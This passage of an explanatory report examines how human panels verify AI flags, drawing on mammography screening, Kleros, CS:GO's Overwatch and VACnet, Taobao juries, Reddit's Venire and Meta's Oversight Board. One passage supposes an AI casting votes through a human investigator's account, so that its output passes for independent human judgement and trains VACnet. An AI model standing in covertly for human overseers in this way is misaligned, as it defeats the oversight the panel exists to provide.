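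Arbiters could often consult earlier images, which the AI did not analyse. About three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the AI cases in arbitration. A mark that the AI flags may look harmless to a person who can see that it hasn't changed in three years. Experience with AI may matter too, since only one of the 22 readers had used it before.

Using AI as a reader also creates more disagreements to settle. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Kelly and colleagues estimated a 60.3% increase in arbitration readings across their five services, although total reading time fell by about a third.

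Another design uses the AI to reopen cases that people have already dismissed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Two readers, and an arbiter where needed, made the usual decision without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the case, two or three arbiters reviewed it again. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by ordinary screening. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration.

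Most of these reviews were quick. Arbiters spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 cases and found three cancers among them. Reviews of one to two minutes led to a recall far more often, but this doesn't prove that longer reviews would have found more cancers, because people spend longer on suspicious images. The women's three-year follow-up was not yet available, so it is unknown how many correct AI flags the arbiters rejected.

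German radiologists had similar results with a "safety net" that alerts them to examinations the AI classifies as suspicious. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, they accepted 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They also sent 8,032 examinations that the AI had classified as normal to a consensus group, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Recalls that followed an accepted alert therefore found cancer much more often (38%) than recalls for examinations that only the radiologists found suspicious (1%).

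Seeing an earlier verdict can also make a reader worse. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision after either a radiologist or an AI system had read the mammogram. Final decisions were right 85.0% of the time after a radiologist and 80.8% after the AI, which was the less accurate first reader. If the cases were equally hard, the earlier verdicts probably influenced the second readers.

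An arbiter for AI flags should therefore judge the case file before seeing the votes, as Warren and colleagues' readers did. The organisation should also send the arbiter some cases that everyone agreed on, and count how often she overrules correct flags as well as wrong ones.

### Escalation among AI judges

Some organisations use AI models as the panel. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how many planted errors AI reviewers find in scientific papers. Three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether a review had found an error, so the results are weak evidence of how people would behave.

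The three models gave 4,084 verdicts by majority vote, and only 6.5% of these were split. If a verdict was split with some ambiguity, or the panel reported low confidence, one model judged the case again with access to the full paper. This happened in 34.9% of cases, mostly because of low confidence. The second judgment confirmed the majority in 92.3% of these cases and reversed it in the rest, which made up 2.7% of all verdicts.

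A low reversal rate could mean that the original verdicts were good, but the second check was not very independent. Anthropic's model did it after it had already voted on the same case as a panel member. The question was also unusually easy, because the judges had a record of each planted error and only had to check whether the review mentioned it. When the models in a similar panel had to decide whether an unplanned criticism of a paper was valid, the correlation between pairs of judges fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.32 and 0.58.

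An organisation can escalate unanimous verdicts when the panel is unsure. To find these cases, it can ask validators how confident they are or try to predict which cases will split. It should give them to someone who hasn't already voted on them.

### Hung juries, casting votes and divided courts

When an American jury can't agree, the judge often urges jurors to keep talking, which puts pressure on the minority to give in. If they still can't agree, the judge can declare a mistrial, and the prosecution can usually try the case again before a new jury.

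A panel of validators could work the same way by requiring unanimity for either outcome and drawing three new people after every split. In the running example, the first panel would agree in 73% of cases. Each case would need 4.1 individual votes on average, and one or two decisions in 1,000 would be wrong, compared with about nine in 1,000 under a majority vote of five people.

The result looks much worse on a case that divides the pool. If 60% would uphold a flag and 40% would dismiss it, only 28% of panels are unanimous. The organisation would need nearly 11 votes on average to settle the case, and would still reach the minority view 23% of the time. If every validator mistakenly agreed with a flag, the first panel would uphold it, and no split would reveal the mistake.

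Repeated panels can also wear down the person judged. A platform that can convene a new panel after a split vote, but not after a unanimous dismissal, has little reason to stop while it still wants to ban someone, so it should set a limit in advance. With a limit of two panels, about 7% of cases in the running example would remain undecided, and the platform should dismiss those flags if the penalty is severe.

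A casting vote settles a tie without starting again. If the chair votes only when the others are tied, and has not seen their reasons, she acts as the extra validator who joins after a split. But if the chair is one of four members and votes a second time to break a tie, the fourth member adds nothing to accuracy. In the running example, this panel is wrong 2.8% of the time, the same as a panel of three.

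Some chairs cast a tie-breaking vote according to convention rather than their own opinion. The Speaker of the British House of Commons, for example, votes to allow further debate where possible, and otherwise to leave things as they are. A panel chair who did the same would be applying a default outcome, which the organisation could write into its rules without needing a chair.

Courts with an even number of judges often use a default rule to resolve ties. The U.S. Supreme Court can divide equally when a seat is empty or a justice steps aside, and the lower court's ruling then stands without setting a national precedent. In 2016, a four-to-four split left in place an order blocking President Barack Obama's plan to protect millions of immigrants from deportation.

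The same rule makes sense for an appeal against a panel's decision, because people have already considered the case once. A first decision on an AI flag has no earlier human ruling behind it, so if the organisation treats the flag as the earlier ruling, the flag decides every tie. Two validators would then uphold 297 of the 300 well-founded flags, but also 133 of the 700 unfounded ones. If ties meant dismissal, they would uphold 243 of the well-founded flags and 7 of the unfounded ones.

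### Larger panels on appeal

Kleros, a private arbitration service on the Ethereum blockchain, sends appeals to larger panels. People apply to serve as jurors by depositing the service's own tokens, and larger deposits improve their chance of selection. A dispute usually starts with three jurors. A losing party who pays the fees can appeal to a panel with twice as many members plus one, so panels grow from three to seven, then 15, then 31.

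| Jurors | Wrong decisions, if each juror is right 90% of the time | Pool split 60–40: panel follows the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 35% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 29% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 21% |
| 31 | under 0.01% | 13% |

If jurors err independently, one appeal removes most mistakes and leaves almost nothing for later appeals to correct. On divisive cases, appeals make the outcome more predictable, but slowly, and reaching the panel of 31 takes 56 votes in total. Because each appeal costs money, a wealthy company can keep appealing longer than the user it accuses.

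Kleros also rewards jurors who vote with the majority, partly with tokens taken from those who don't. The idea is that jurors who can't coordinate will each expect the others to vote for the truth, and so will vote for it too. This can fail when a juror knows something the others don't.

Suppose a juror gains ten tokens if she votes with the majority and loses ten if she doesn't. She reads Urdu and knows a post is harmless, but she thinks each of the other two jurors has a 70% chance of upholding the flag. If she votes honestly, she has a 51% chance of being in the majority, and her expected gain is 0.2 tokens. If she votes to uphold, the chance is 91% and her expected gain is 8.2 tokens.

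Appeals weaken this incentive because Kleros compares a juror's vote with the final ruling. A juror who expects an appeal to reveal what the post says does better to vote honestly. This protects honest jurors only where an appeal is likely, and many users won't pay to contest the removal of one post. Selecting jurors by deposit also lets a rich enough attacker buy a larger share of the seats. An organisation that wants independent votes can use the larger appeal panels without the reward.

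### Default outcomes and deadlines

Some cases will still be undecided when the time runs out. The organisation needs to choose a default outcome for these cases in advance, and the choice should depend on which mistake is easier to undo.

With no votes, or with one vote on each side, a flag in the running example has a 30% chance of being right. Upholding it by default makes sense only if a wrongful dismissal is more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful uphold. If only 3% of flags were well-founded, it would have to be more than 32 times as bad. A mistake that someone can quickly put right is less bad than a permanent one, so reversibility often settles the question:

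| The AI flags | While the case is pending | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| A rude joke | Leave it up | Dismiss the flag |
| A post with someone's home address | Hide the post | Keep it hidden for a fixed period and call in an arbiter |
| A trader accused of fake reviews | Hide the disputed reviews, but let the trader keep selling | Dismiss the flag and restore the reviews |
| A scan that may show a tumour | Tell the patient that the result is not final | Order a second scan |
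| A conversation that may precede an attack | Preserve the evidence and alert a senior reviewer | Require that reviewer to decide |

No automatic outcome suits the last case, because reporting everyone by default would send the police to many innocent people, and dismissing by default could leave someone in danger. The organisation needs a named person on duty who can decide alone and must do so within an hour.

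Temporary measures are less reversible than they look. A post about today's election loses most of its value if the platform restores it next week, and the speech in Pakistan's parliament would have been less newsworthy after a long delay. Every temporary measure should therefore expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it and gives a reason.

It is often better to wait until one validator upholds a flag before imposing a temporary measure. In the running example, acting on every flag would affect all 700 harmless cases. Waiting would reduce that to 70 and still cover 270 of the 300 well-founded ones. The delay does little harm for most posts, but even a few minutes may be too long if a post reveals someone's home address. The other validators should not see that a temporary measure is in force, because they may treat it as evidence that the flag is right.

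The deadline should depend on how fast the harm grows. Waiting for a split before calling the third validator takes time, so in urgent cases the organisation should ask all three at once. It should also set an earlier deadline for each validator and call the next name on the list when someone misses it. If each person misses that deadline 10% of the time, one round of replacements increases the share of full panels from 73% to 97%.

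Any default outcome for missed deadlines gives somebody a reason to delay. If the default is dismissal, a bribed validator can help a guilty user by not voting. If it is a ban, managers who want the ban can understaff the panel. The organisation should record which decisions came from the default, publish their number, and keep the affected cases open to a late vote. A user who loses an account because nobody voted in time should be told so, and should get a full panel without paying for an appeal.

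## Panels of users in games and marketplaces

Some companies with millions of users have let panels of those users decide cases. The closest precedent for a panel that checks AI flags is the online shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, where an AI system supplied some of the cases that panels of players decided.

### How Overwatch worked

Valve, the game's maker, introduced its panels in May 2013 under the name Overwatch (Veselka, *Counter-Strike*, 2013). The panels judged players accused of cheating or griefing (deliberately spoiling the game for others). Common cheats include aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, which reveal opponents behind walls.

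Valve called its validators investigators. It chose them by competitive wins, account age, hours played, skill rank and how rarely other players had reported them, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *CS:GO - Overwatch guide*. Valve's public criteria were vague. Players believed they needed about 150 wins and the rank of Gold Nova 1 to qualify, according to Esports Edition's *No Cheaters Allowed* (2017).

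Each investigator watched eight rounds, about ten minutes of play, taken at random from the accused player's match. The replay labeled that player "The Suspect" and left out all other players' names and all text and voice chat. Valve told investigators to presume innocence. They chose between "Insufficient Evidence" and "Evident beyond a reasonable doubt" on each of four charges.

Removing the chat also removed evidence. A player who aims at a corner before an opponent appears may have a wallhack, or may have heard a teammate's warning that the investigator can't hear. Esports Edition reports that the replays also ran at half the tick rate (the number of game updates per second) of Valve's servers, so a fast but honest turn could look robotic. A smoke cloud with a small gap in it could look solid. Every investigator on a case saw the same flawed replay, so more votes would not reliably correct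 these mistakes.

Valve did not disclose how many guilty votes a ban required. According to its launch announcement, quoted in PC Gamer's *CS:GO community to regulate itself through "Overwatch"*, investigators had to "collectively agree". Rock Paper Shotgun interprets this as a unanimous vote, and reports that Overwatch threw out cases with mixed votes and no obvious conclusion. If the vote had to be unanimous, one investigator who sided with a cheater could prevent a ban.

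Investigators gained points for agreeing with the large majority of their colleagues and lost points for disagreeing. A higher score earned them more of the game's experience points, and people who had taken part before could receive more cases. Rock Paper Shotgun does not report that any of this affected the weight of a vote.

An organisation can weight validators' votes by past accuracy using odds. A vote from a validator who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that their verdict is correct by nine, while a vote from one who is right 70% of the time multiplies them by about 2.3. Two of the weaker validators together multiply the odds by 5.4, so the stronger one should outvote both. But the accuracy figures have to come from cases with known answers. If they measure agreement with the majority, as Overwatch's scores did, people who vote as a bloc can raise one another's scores even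 when they are wrong.

Valve used some cases with known answers while Overwatch was in beta, including replays of professional players, whose honest play can look like cheating. According to PCGamesN's *Counter-Strike*, investigators correctly dismissed every test case, and found disruptive behaviour in 90% of cases with many reports. PCGamesN doesn't give the number of test cases, but if there had been 30, a panel that wrongly convicted 10% of innocent players would still have had a 4% chance of dismissing them all. The test cases all involved innocent players, so they couldn't show how many cheaters investigators missed.

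### VACnet and the investigators

Valve later built VACnet, a neural network that looked for cheaters by studying how players aimed. John McDonald, a Valve programmer, explained the system at a developers' conference in 2018. According to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*, it worked like this:

1. For each shot, the system recorded how the player's aim moved from half a second before firing to a quarter of a second afterwards. It added details such as the weapon, the distance and whether the shot hit.
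2. It collected 140 shots from an eight-round period.
3. The network estimated how likely a human investigator would be to convict the player on that evidence.
4. Overwatch investigators judged the suspects that VACnet submitted, and the network learned from their verdicts.

Players continued to report one another. Investigators convicted in 80–95% of VACnet's cases but in only 15–30% of the cases players submitted, depending on the time of year and whether the game was on sale. VACnet therefore saved investigators a lot of work, since at those rates 100 convictions required 105–125 VACnet cases, compared with 333–667 player reports.

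The conviction rates don't measure accuracy, because some convictions may have been wrong. VACnet makes this problem worse, because Valve trained it to predict what investigators would decide, not whether someone had cheated. If investigators mistook a skilled player's quick turns for an aimbot, the network would learn to flag quick turns. Investigators would then convict more skilled players, and the conviction rate would stay high.

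Suppose VACnet submits 1,000 cases, 100 of them against innocent players, and panels of three convict by majority. If each investigator judges 90% of players correctly, whether they cheated or not, the panels convict about 875 cheaters and three innocent players, a conviction rate of 88%. Now suppose the innocent players flagged by VACnet look so suspicious in the footage that each investigator wrongly convicts 60% of them. The panels then convict about 65 innocent players, and the conviction rate rises to 94%. Both rates fall within the range McDonald gave.

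Some evidence suggests that VACnet was finding real cheaters. For a while after Valve quietly introduced it to a two-against-two version of the game, 99% of its cases there ended in conviction. McDonald said that rates close to 100% tended to last only until cheaters adapted. Innocent players have no cheat to change, so this pattern suggests that VACnet was detecting actual cheating. GDC Vault's summary of McDonald's talk, *Robocalypse Now*, also says that some types of cheating had fallen by a factor of one hundred, but that is Valve's own figure.

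Keeping the player reports was a useful precaution because they gave investigators cases that VACnet had not flagged, so the network could learn about cheats it did not yet detect. It could still learn only about cheats that investigators spotted, and McDonald acknowledged that subtle ones remained difficult.

### A ring of cheaters

In August 2020 a cheater known as Kessi told the YouTuber Sparkles that cheaters had infiltrated Overwatch. Wozniak reports in *Cheater Ring in CS:GO Kept Itself Safe for Years While Banning Others* that the replays hid suspects' names, but outside tools could reveal who they were. The cheaters could then dismiss cases against their friends and convict people they disliked. They also used automated reports to get their targets' cases into Overwatch.

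Kessi had never been banned, even after cheating in several games in a row. Then his friends turned on him and reported him as a group, and he received a ban of more than 30 days.

Most of what is known about the ring comes from this interview. Wozniak's account and Rubio's *CS:GO hackers cheat Overwatch system to circumvent bans* both rely on it, so they don't confirm each other. Kessi knew the methods first-hand but had a reason to hurt the people he was describing. Some details have other support. Rubio names three well-known members of the Counter-Strike community, Erik Flom, Adam Polen and Jacob Winneche, as legitimate players whom report bots had targeted. Blazewicz reports in *Cheaters Banning Innocent CS:GO Players Caught Valve's Attention* that one of Valve's developers responded with a short post, but that the company did not explain what it had changed.

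Nobody outside Valve knows what share of the votes the ring controlled. If a ban did require a unanimous vote, the earlier capture calculation suggests that a small ring in a large pool could have kept friends from being banned far more often than it could have gotten innocent players banned.

Honest investigators may have helped the ring without knowing it. In Wozniak's example, a player stops playing out of frustration with cheating opponents, who then file many reports against him. An honest investigator who sees him standing still might reasonably vote to convict him of griefing. Sealed votes and a high threshold offer little protection when the ring can choose which true but misleading footage reaches the panel.

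Valve's fix was meant to stop automated reports from influencing verdicts, but it did not completely hide suspects' identities, according to AFK Gaming's *Valve Developer Claims to Have Put a Stop to ‘Report Botting’*. McDonald had claimed about two years earlier that report bots no longer worked. Kessi recommended removing the identifying data from Overwatch cases altogether. Facebook's moderators had a similar problem, because their names were hidden only while the software worked as intended.

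### An AI in an investigator's seat

An investigator could also have let his own AI vote through his account. Suppose the AI had judged 15,000 Overwatch cases. At ten minutes per replay, a person would have needed 2,500 hours, or more than 100 days without a break. That many votes from one account should have prompted a check, and a daily limit on cases would have slowed the AI down.

Even an accurate AI would be a problem here, because Valve used investigators' verdicts to train VACnet on people's judgments of the evidence, and this account would have supplied another AI's output instead. If many investigators used the same program, their votes would also share its mistakes while appearing to come from separate people.

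One busy account can also have far more influence than its share of the pool suggests. Suppose 999 of a pool's 1,000 investigators each judge one case a day, and the other, an AI, judges 100. The AI is 0.1% of the pool but casts about 9% of the votes. An organisation estimating its exposure to corrupt members therefore needs to consider how many votes each account casts, as well as the number of accounts.

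### Overwatch in Counter-Strike 2

Valve disabled Overwatch around the time it announced Counter-Strike 2, the game's successor, and restored it on 25 April 2024, according to GGRecon's *What does Overwatch mean in CS2?*. That version seems either to have been short-lived or to have reached few players. *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Valve had unexpectedly brought the system back for a limited number of users.

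In the latest version of Overwatch, players still judge whether someone cheated, but their verdicts train VACnet and do not directly affect the suspect, so it is no longer a panel in the sense used here. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) reports that the system picks out the suspicious scenes for them. A data miner cited in Championat's *Valve запустила бета-версию нового «Патруля» в CS 2 на базе VACNet* found that each clip lasts only 10 to 15 seconds.

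This means a ring can't ban an enemy just by voting against him, although it could still give VACnet false labels. Short clips are quicker to judge than eight rounds, but they leave out most of the player's behaviour. If reviewers see only scenes the AI has already flagged as suspicious, their votes can't be used to identify what it has missed.

VACnet seems to have become more prominent in enforcement. Counter-Strike 2 now attributes some bans to it by name, according to Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system*. Rambler's *Valve исправила баг, позволявший читерам обходить VACnet в CS 2* reports that Valve fixed a bug that let some cheaters avoid VACnet's checks. If such a system is the only check, nobody notices the players it fails to examine.

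### Taobao's volunteer juries

Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba, uses panels of volunteers to settle disputes. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024) reports that these volunteers had cast more than 100 million votes on 16 million cases by the end of 2018. The study covers disputes in which a buyer wanted a refund and the seller refused. Because a person raised each complaint, not an AI system, the study is better evidence about how users vote than about how well they check AI flags.

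Taobao's jurors needed at least a year's registration and a good credit history, and had to pass exams after training. They voted separately and anonymously, without seeing the names of the buyer or seller. The first side to get 16 votes won, so a panel had between 16 and 31 members. In August 2017 Taobao lowered the threshold to seven votes, so panels had seven to 13 members, and in January 2018 it raised the threshold back to 16. Half of all cases finished within 73 minutes under the seven-vote rule and within 22 hours under the 16-vote rule. Taobao's own staff usually took three or four days.

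Sellers complained that the juries favoured buyers, who made up about 80% of jurors. Kwan and colleagues had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so they compared how buyers and sellers voted on the same case. Taobao distributed cases almost at random, so a consistent difference between the two groups points to bias, but it doesn't show whether buyers, sellers or both were biased.

The data contained 6.2 million votes on 618,329 cases. Sellers were about four percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. Only about 40% of votes went to sellers overall, so this made a seller about 10% more likely to vote for another seller. Difficulty and experience both changed the size of the gap:

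| Votes compared | Gap between seller and buyer jurors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes | 4.1 |
| Later votes, after the first three agreed | 3.3 |
| Later votes, after the first three split | 4.5 |
| Jurors with no experience | 23 |
| Jurors with the experience behind the median vote | 1.3 |

The last row describes very experienced jurors, because a few enthusiasts cast most of the votes and the median vote came from someone who had decided more than 10,000 cases. The median juror had earned only about 141 experience points, the reward for 14 cases. The gap at that level is about 14 percentage points by the study's formula, so most jurors in the pool were far more biased than the few who cast most of the votes.

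Less biased jurors may stay longer, which would make experience look more useful than it is. Kwan and colleagues therefore followed the same jurors over time and found that their bias fell as they judged more cases. The fall was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, but it was clearer among jurors who had been active for at least 25 days.

Feedback increased bias among Taobao's jurors. When they returned, the site showed them the outcomes of the cases they had voted on during their last active day. If their own side, buyers or sellers, had lost more often than they thought it should, they favoured it more strongly afterwards. When the share of such losses rose by 20 percentage points, the gap between buyers and sellers widened by about six. Validators may react differently to feedback on decoys, because a decoy has a known answer, while a majority verdict may only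 show that other people disagreed.

Kwan and colleagues then simulated how often the bias changed the winner. Under the seven-vote rule, it changed 0.3% of outcomes if only sellers were biased and 2.2% if only buyers were, which would be about 13,000 of the disputes in the data. Most cases were not close enough for a few biased votes to change the result.

In the simulation, raising the threshold to 16 votes reduced the number of affected outcomes by only 5% to 17%, while more than doubling the number of votes. Experienced jurors usually responded first, so the additional votes came from less experienced, more biased people. Doubling the number of new recruits made the problem 15% to 17% worse.

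Sending close cases to experienced jurors worked better. If the first five votes split three to two, only experienced jurors could cast the remaining votes. This reduced the number of affected outcomes by 41% to 71% with almost no change in the number of votes. A quota requiring sellers to cast half of all votes would do less to reduce the bias. It would raise the average share of votes for the seller by only a little over one percentage point and leave inexperienced jurors as biased as before.

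### Which safeguards held

Long membership did not keep cheaters out of Overwatch. Wozniak suggests that these cheaters may once have played honestly, or may have hidden their cheating well. Taobao's own staff believed that few, if any, of its jurors had been hired to influence a case, but Kwan and colleagues were looking for bias rather than bribery. Taobao did make collusion difficult. It waited until enough cases had accumulated, put them into random batches, sent each batch to a random set of jurors and shuffled the order of the cases for each juror.

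Anonymity also worked better when the case file left out names. In Overwatch, cheaters' tools could apparently recover the suspect's identity from the case file. Taobao withheld the names of buyers and sellers from its jurors and sent cases that depended on sensitive information to its own staff.

Overwatch rewarded investigators for agreeing with the majority. Taobao gave jurors ten experience points for each refund dispute, however they voted. Taobao's design is safer because jurors lose nothing by disagreeing. The study can't show how much this helped, since Taobao never rewarded agreement with the majority during the period studied.

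Taobao's main weakness may be its reliance on a small group of very active jurors. The top 1%, about 1,555 people, cast more than 70% of the votes in the data. A briber could do more damage by recruiting some of them than by signing up thousands of beginners. Limiting votes per person would reduce that risk, but would also send more cases to the inexperienced jurors who showed the most bias. An organisation could use the experienced jurors mainly for close cases and audit those jurors' votes more carefully than other votes.

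The two systems differed most in how they handled mistakes. An Overwatch ban applied only to one game, according to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, but Valve's support staff could not remove or shorten it, even for an innocent player whom the ring had convicted. Taobao users could appeal to customer service, although fewer than 100 of more than 600,000 cases are marked as appealed in the data. The losers may have accepted the verdicts or decided that a small refund wasn't worth another argument.

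## Content-moderation panels: Reddit moderators and Meta's Oversight Board

Taobao required at least seven votes to settle any dispute, but on Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities, one volunteer moderator usually decides whether a comment stays up. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators reviewed the same comments from a large community. The moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in one study and 13% in the other, though the paper elsewhere gives the second figure as 16%. Most such disagreements go unnoticed because nobody else reviews the case.

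Reviewing every comment twice would at least double the work of unpaid moderators, so a tool called Venire sends only some cases to several moderators. It uses AI to predict where a team will disagree, not to flag violations. The evidence below is therefore about when to call a panel and provides little information about how well panels check AI flags.

### How Venire chooses cases

A moderator who opens a reported comment in Venire votes to keep or remove it, and can also start a panel. She can see how the AI model predicts each of her colleagues would vote. Venire recommends a panel if the model predicts that less than 70% of the team would agree. If she declines to start one, a pop-up may prompt her to reconsider, either because predicted agreement is below 70% or because the model predicts that at least 80% of the team would disagree with her vote.

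A panel case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators do not see earlier votes before casting their own. Any moderator interested in a case can join its panel, because members are not selected at random.

The model is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It works in three steps:

1. The software puts a marker that stands for one moderator in front of the comment's text.
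2. BERT turns the marker into a list of numbers that reflects both the comment and that moderator's past decisions. A final layer converts the list into a probability that she would remove the comment.
3. The software repeats this for every moderator and combines the results into *M*, the share of the team expected to remove the comment, and *D*, the chance that two moderators picked at random would disagree.

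In a large team, *D* is roughly 2*M*(1 − *M*). If the model predicts that 90% of the team would remove a comment, *D* is about 0.18. *D* reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the team is evenly split. A model could be trained to predict *D* directly, but this would require many comments judged by several moderators, and a moderation log normally contains one decision per comment.

### Why one test needed twice as many panels

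Koshy and colleagues first tested the model on 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. They simulated a single moderator by picking one of the five ratings at random. If the comment went to a panel, they drew a second rating, and a third if the first two disagreed. They checked how often the result matched the majority rating of all five people.

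The best method sent panels the cases where the first vote differed most from the predicted majority. It nearly matched the consistency of full panel review while sending just over 30% of cases to panels. Choosing the cases with the highest *D* hardly improved consistency, even though the system was meant to find disagreements.

This is because, when a team is closely split, a panel of three follows the minority almost as often as one person does. But if 90% of the team would keep a comment and the first moderator removes it, two more moderators will both vote to restore it 81% of the time. Cases with a high *D* are still useful for discovering which rules the team disagrees about.

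The second test was closer to real moderation. Koshy and colleagues asked online workers to apply a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to try to change their opinions. This time, about 60% of cases had to go to panels to get nearly the same consistency as full review.

| | Toxicity ratings | Rudeness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comments used to train the model | about 80,700 | 3,280 |
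| Ratings per training comment | 5 | 1 |
| Correct predictions of one person's vote | 82% | 73% |
| Correct predictions of the majority | 87% | 77% |
| Correct predictions of whether people would be divided | 70% | 62% |
| Share of cases sent to panels to nearly match full review | just over 30% | about 60% |

In the second test, the model had far less training data, no two people judged the same training comment, and the task was different. Koshy and colleagues did not test these causes separately, so nobody knows how much a bigger log would help. A new community would probably start closer to 60% than to 30%.

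The model's predictions of disagreement are weaker than they look. In the first test, 30% of comments divided the raters, so always predicting agreement would also have been right 70% of the time. In the second, the published error rates imply that about 39% of comments were divisive, so always predicting agreement would have scored about 61%. The model scored 62%, as did people paid ten cents for each correct prediction. In both tests, its scores did rank divisive comments somewhat above the others, as a system for allocating panels requires.

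Both tests also treat the majority opinion as the right answer, and the simulated panels drew their votes from the same people who made up that majority. The tests therefore measure how well a few votes match the opinion of a larger group. If all the raters misread a joke in the same way, the simulation scores their mistake as correct.

### Six moderators try Venire

Before building the final version, Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators. Most wanted consistent decisions, but five worried about the extra work and four thought the panel feature might go unused. One suggested that the model should require a panel instead of recommending one, because people don't always notice when they might be wrong. Five preferred binding votes, and one preferred a version in which other moderators only made suggestions.

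Six moderators then tried the finished system for about 20 minutes each, acting as newcomers to r/ChangeMyView and judging real reported comments. The model was trained on 3,369 decisions by that community's moderators and classified 75% of the test comments correctly.

All six moderators started panels when they were unsure. Five said the model's predictions affected whether they started one, usually because a prediction differed from their own view. Four also used a prediction that matched their view as a reason not to bother their colleagues. Three said the predictions did not change what they thought of the comment, and two tried to make up their minds before looking at the prediction.

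More worryingly, one moderator said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". In such a case the model's prediction in effect decides the outcome, and no second person looks at the comment. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice when a prediction sways them. The study had no comparison group and did not take place in a live community, so it shows how moderators might use Venire, but not whether their decisions improved.

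### The Oversight Board's rules

Meta's Oversight Board spends much longer on each case and decides far fewer of them. People can appeal to it after they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can refer cases itself. A committee of at least three Board members selects cases by majority vote, although a majority of the whole Board can override it. According to the Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025, a standard case then goes through these steps:

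1. The Board's staff assign the case to five members, at random among those who are available and eligible. At least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects. The bylaws divide the world into seven regions.
2. The panel receives the user's statement, Meta's history of the case and Meta's reasons. It can ask Meta and outside experts for more, though Meta may refuse on several grounds, including legal and privacy concerns.
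3. The five deliberate in private. If one can't attend, the Board reschedules the meeting or replaces that member.
4. Everyone must vote. The Board's general rule is that a majority decides, so three votes settle a choice between two outcomes.
5. The panel drafts a decision with its reasons, and includes any dissenting views if it can't reach consensus.
6. The whole Board reviews the draft. If a majority of the Board wants the case reconsidered, a new panel takes it.

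The Board publishes its members' names but not who sat on each panel. The bylaws give safety as the reason. Absences and abstentions cannot deadlock a panel.

Review by the whole Board guards against an unrepresentative panel. If a large board is split 60–40, a random panel of five follows the minority 32% of the time. If the majority sent back every such decision once, and the new panel voted independently, the minority view would prevail only about 10% of the time. In practice the new panel isn't independent, because its members have already had the chance to read the first draft and their colleagues' comments. That probably lowers the figure further, but it also means the second panel comes to the case less fresh than the first.

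A faster route exists for exceptional cases, such as posts that could have urgent consequences offline:

| | Standard | Expedited |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the case | The selection committee | The co-chairs, on a referral from Meta or with its consent |
| Time for a decision | The Board aims for 90 days from announcing the case | At most 30 days |
| Panel | Five members, drawn at random where possible | The bylaws give no number or method of selection |
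| User's statement | Part of the case file | The Board may shorten the time for it or do without |
| Review by the whole Board | Yes | No |

In addition to those 90 days, a user has 15 days to appeal, the committee has up to another 90 days to choose the case, and Meta has seven days to carry out the decision. A standard case can therefore take more than six months from Meta's final answer without anyone missing a target. The expedited route saves much of that time by giving up the random draw's guarantee and the check by the whole Board, in the cases where a mistake may be most dangerous. Meta can take interim measures while it waits.

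### A record without an error rate

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals, a third more than the year before, and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Of the decisions, 32 were standard, 31 were summary and two were expedited.

The annual report does not give the share of decisions that overturned Meta, the share with a dissent or the number that went to a new panel. The last two figures would be especially useful to anyone designing a panel. If no cases went to a new panel, the original panels may be excellent, or the review stage may have no effect.

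A count of the Oversight Board's overturned decisions needs to separate summary decisions from other types. A summary decision covers a post on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Counting the 31 summary decisions from 2024 as overturned would give the Board an overturn rate of 48% for that year, even if it had agreed with Meta in every other case. The Board also overrules Meta when the company stands by its decision. In 2026, for example, it ordered the removal of a deepfake that attacked refugees, according to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*.

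Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes between users in the European Union and social media platforms in the twelve months to March 2026. Over half were eligible. Where the Centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave potentially harmful content up.

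Users dispute the decisions they dislike, and the Oversight Board then picks cases partly for their difficulty and importance, so neither body's figures can show how often platforms are wrong overall.

### Money, selection and scale

Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, through a trust from which Meta can't take the money back. The bylaws forbid removing members because of their decisions on content. In May 2026 Meta promised another $13 million, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this secured the Board's work through 2028.

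A trust protects only money that Meta has already paid. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Meta has told members it may stop paying after 2028, that it has already cut the Board's funding significantly, and that staff expect more layoffs. Members can keep their posts after a ruling Meta dislikes, but they know the Board itself depends on the company's goodwill.

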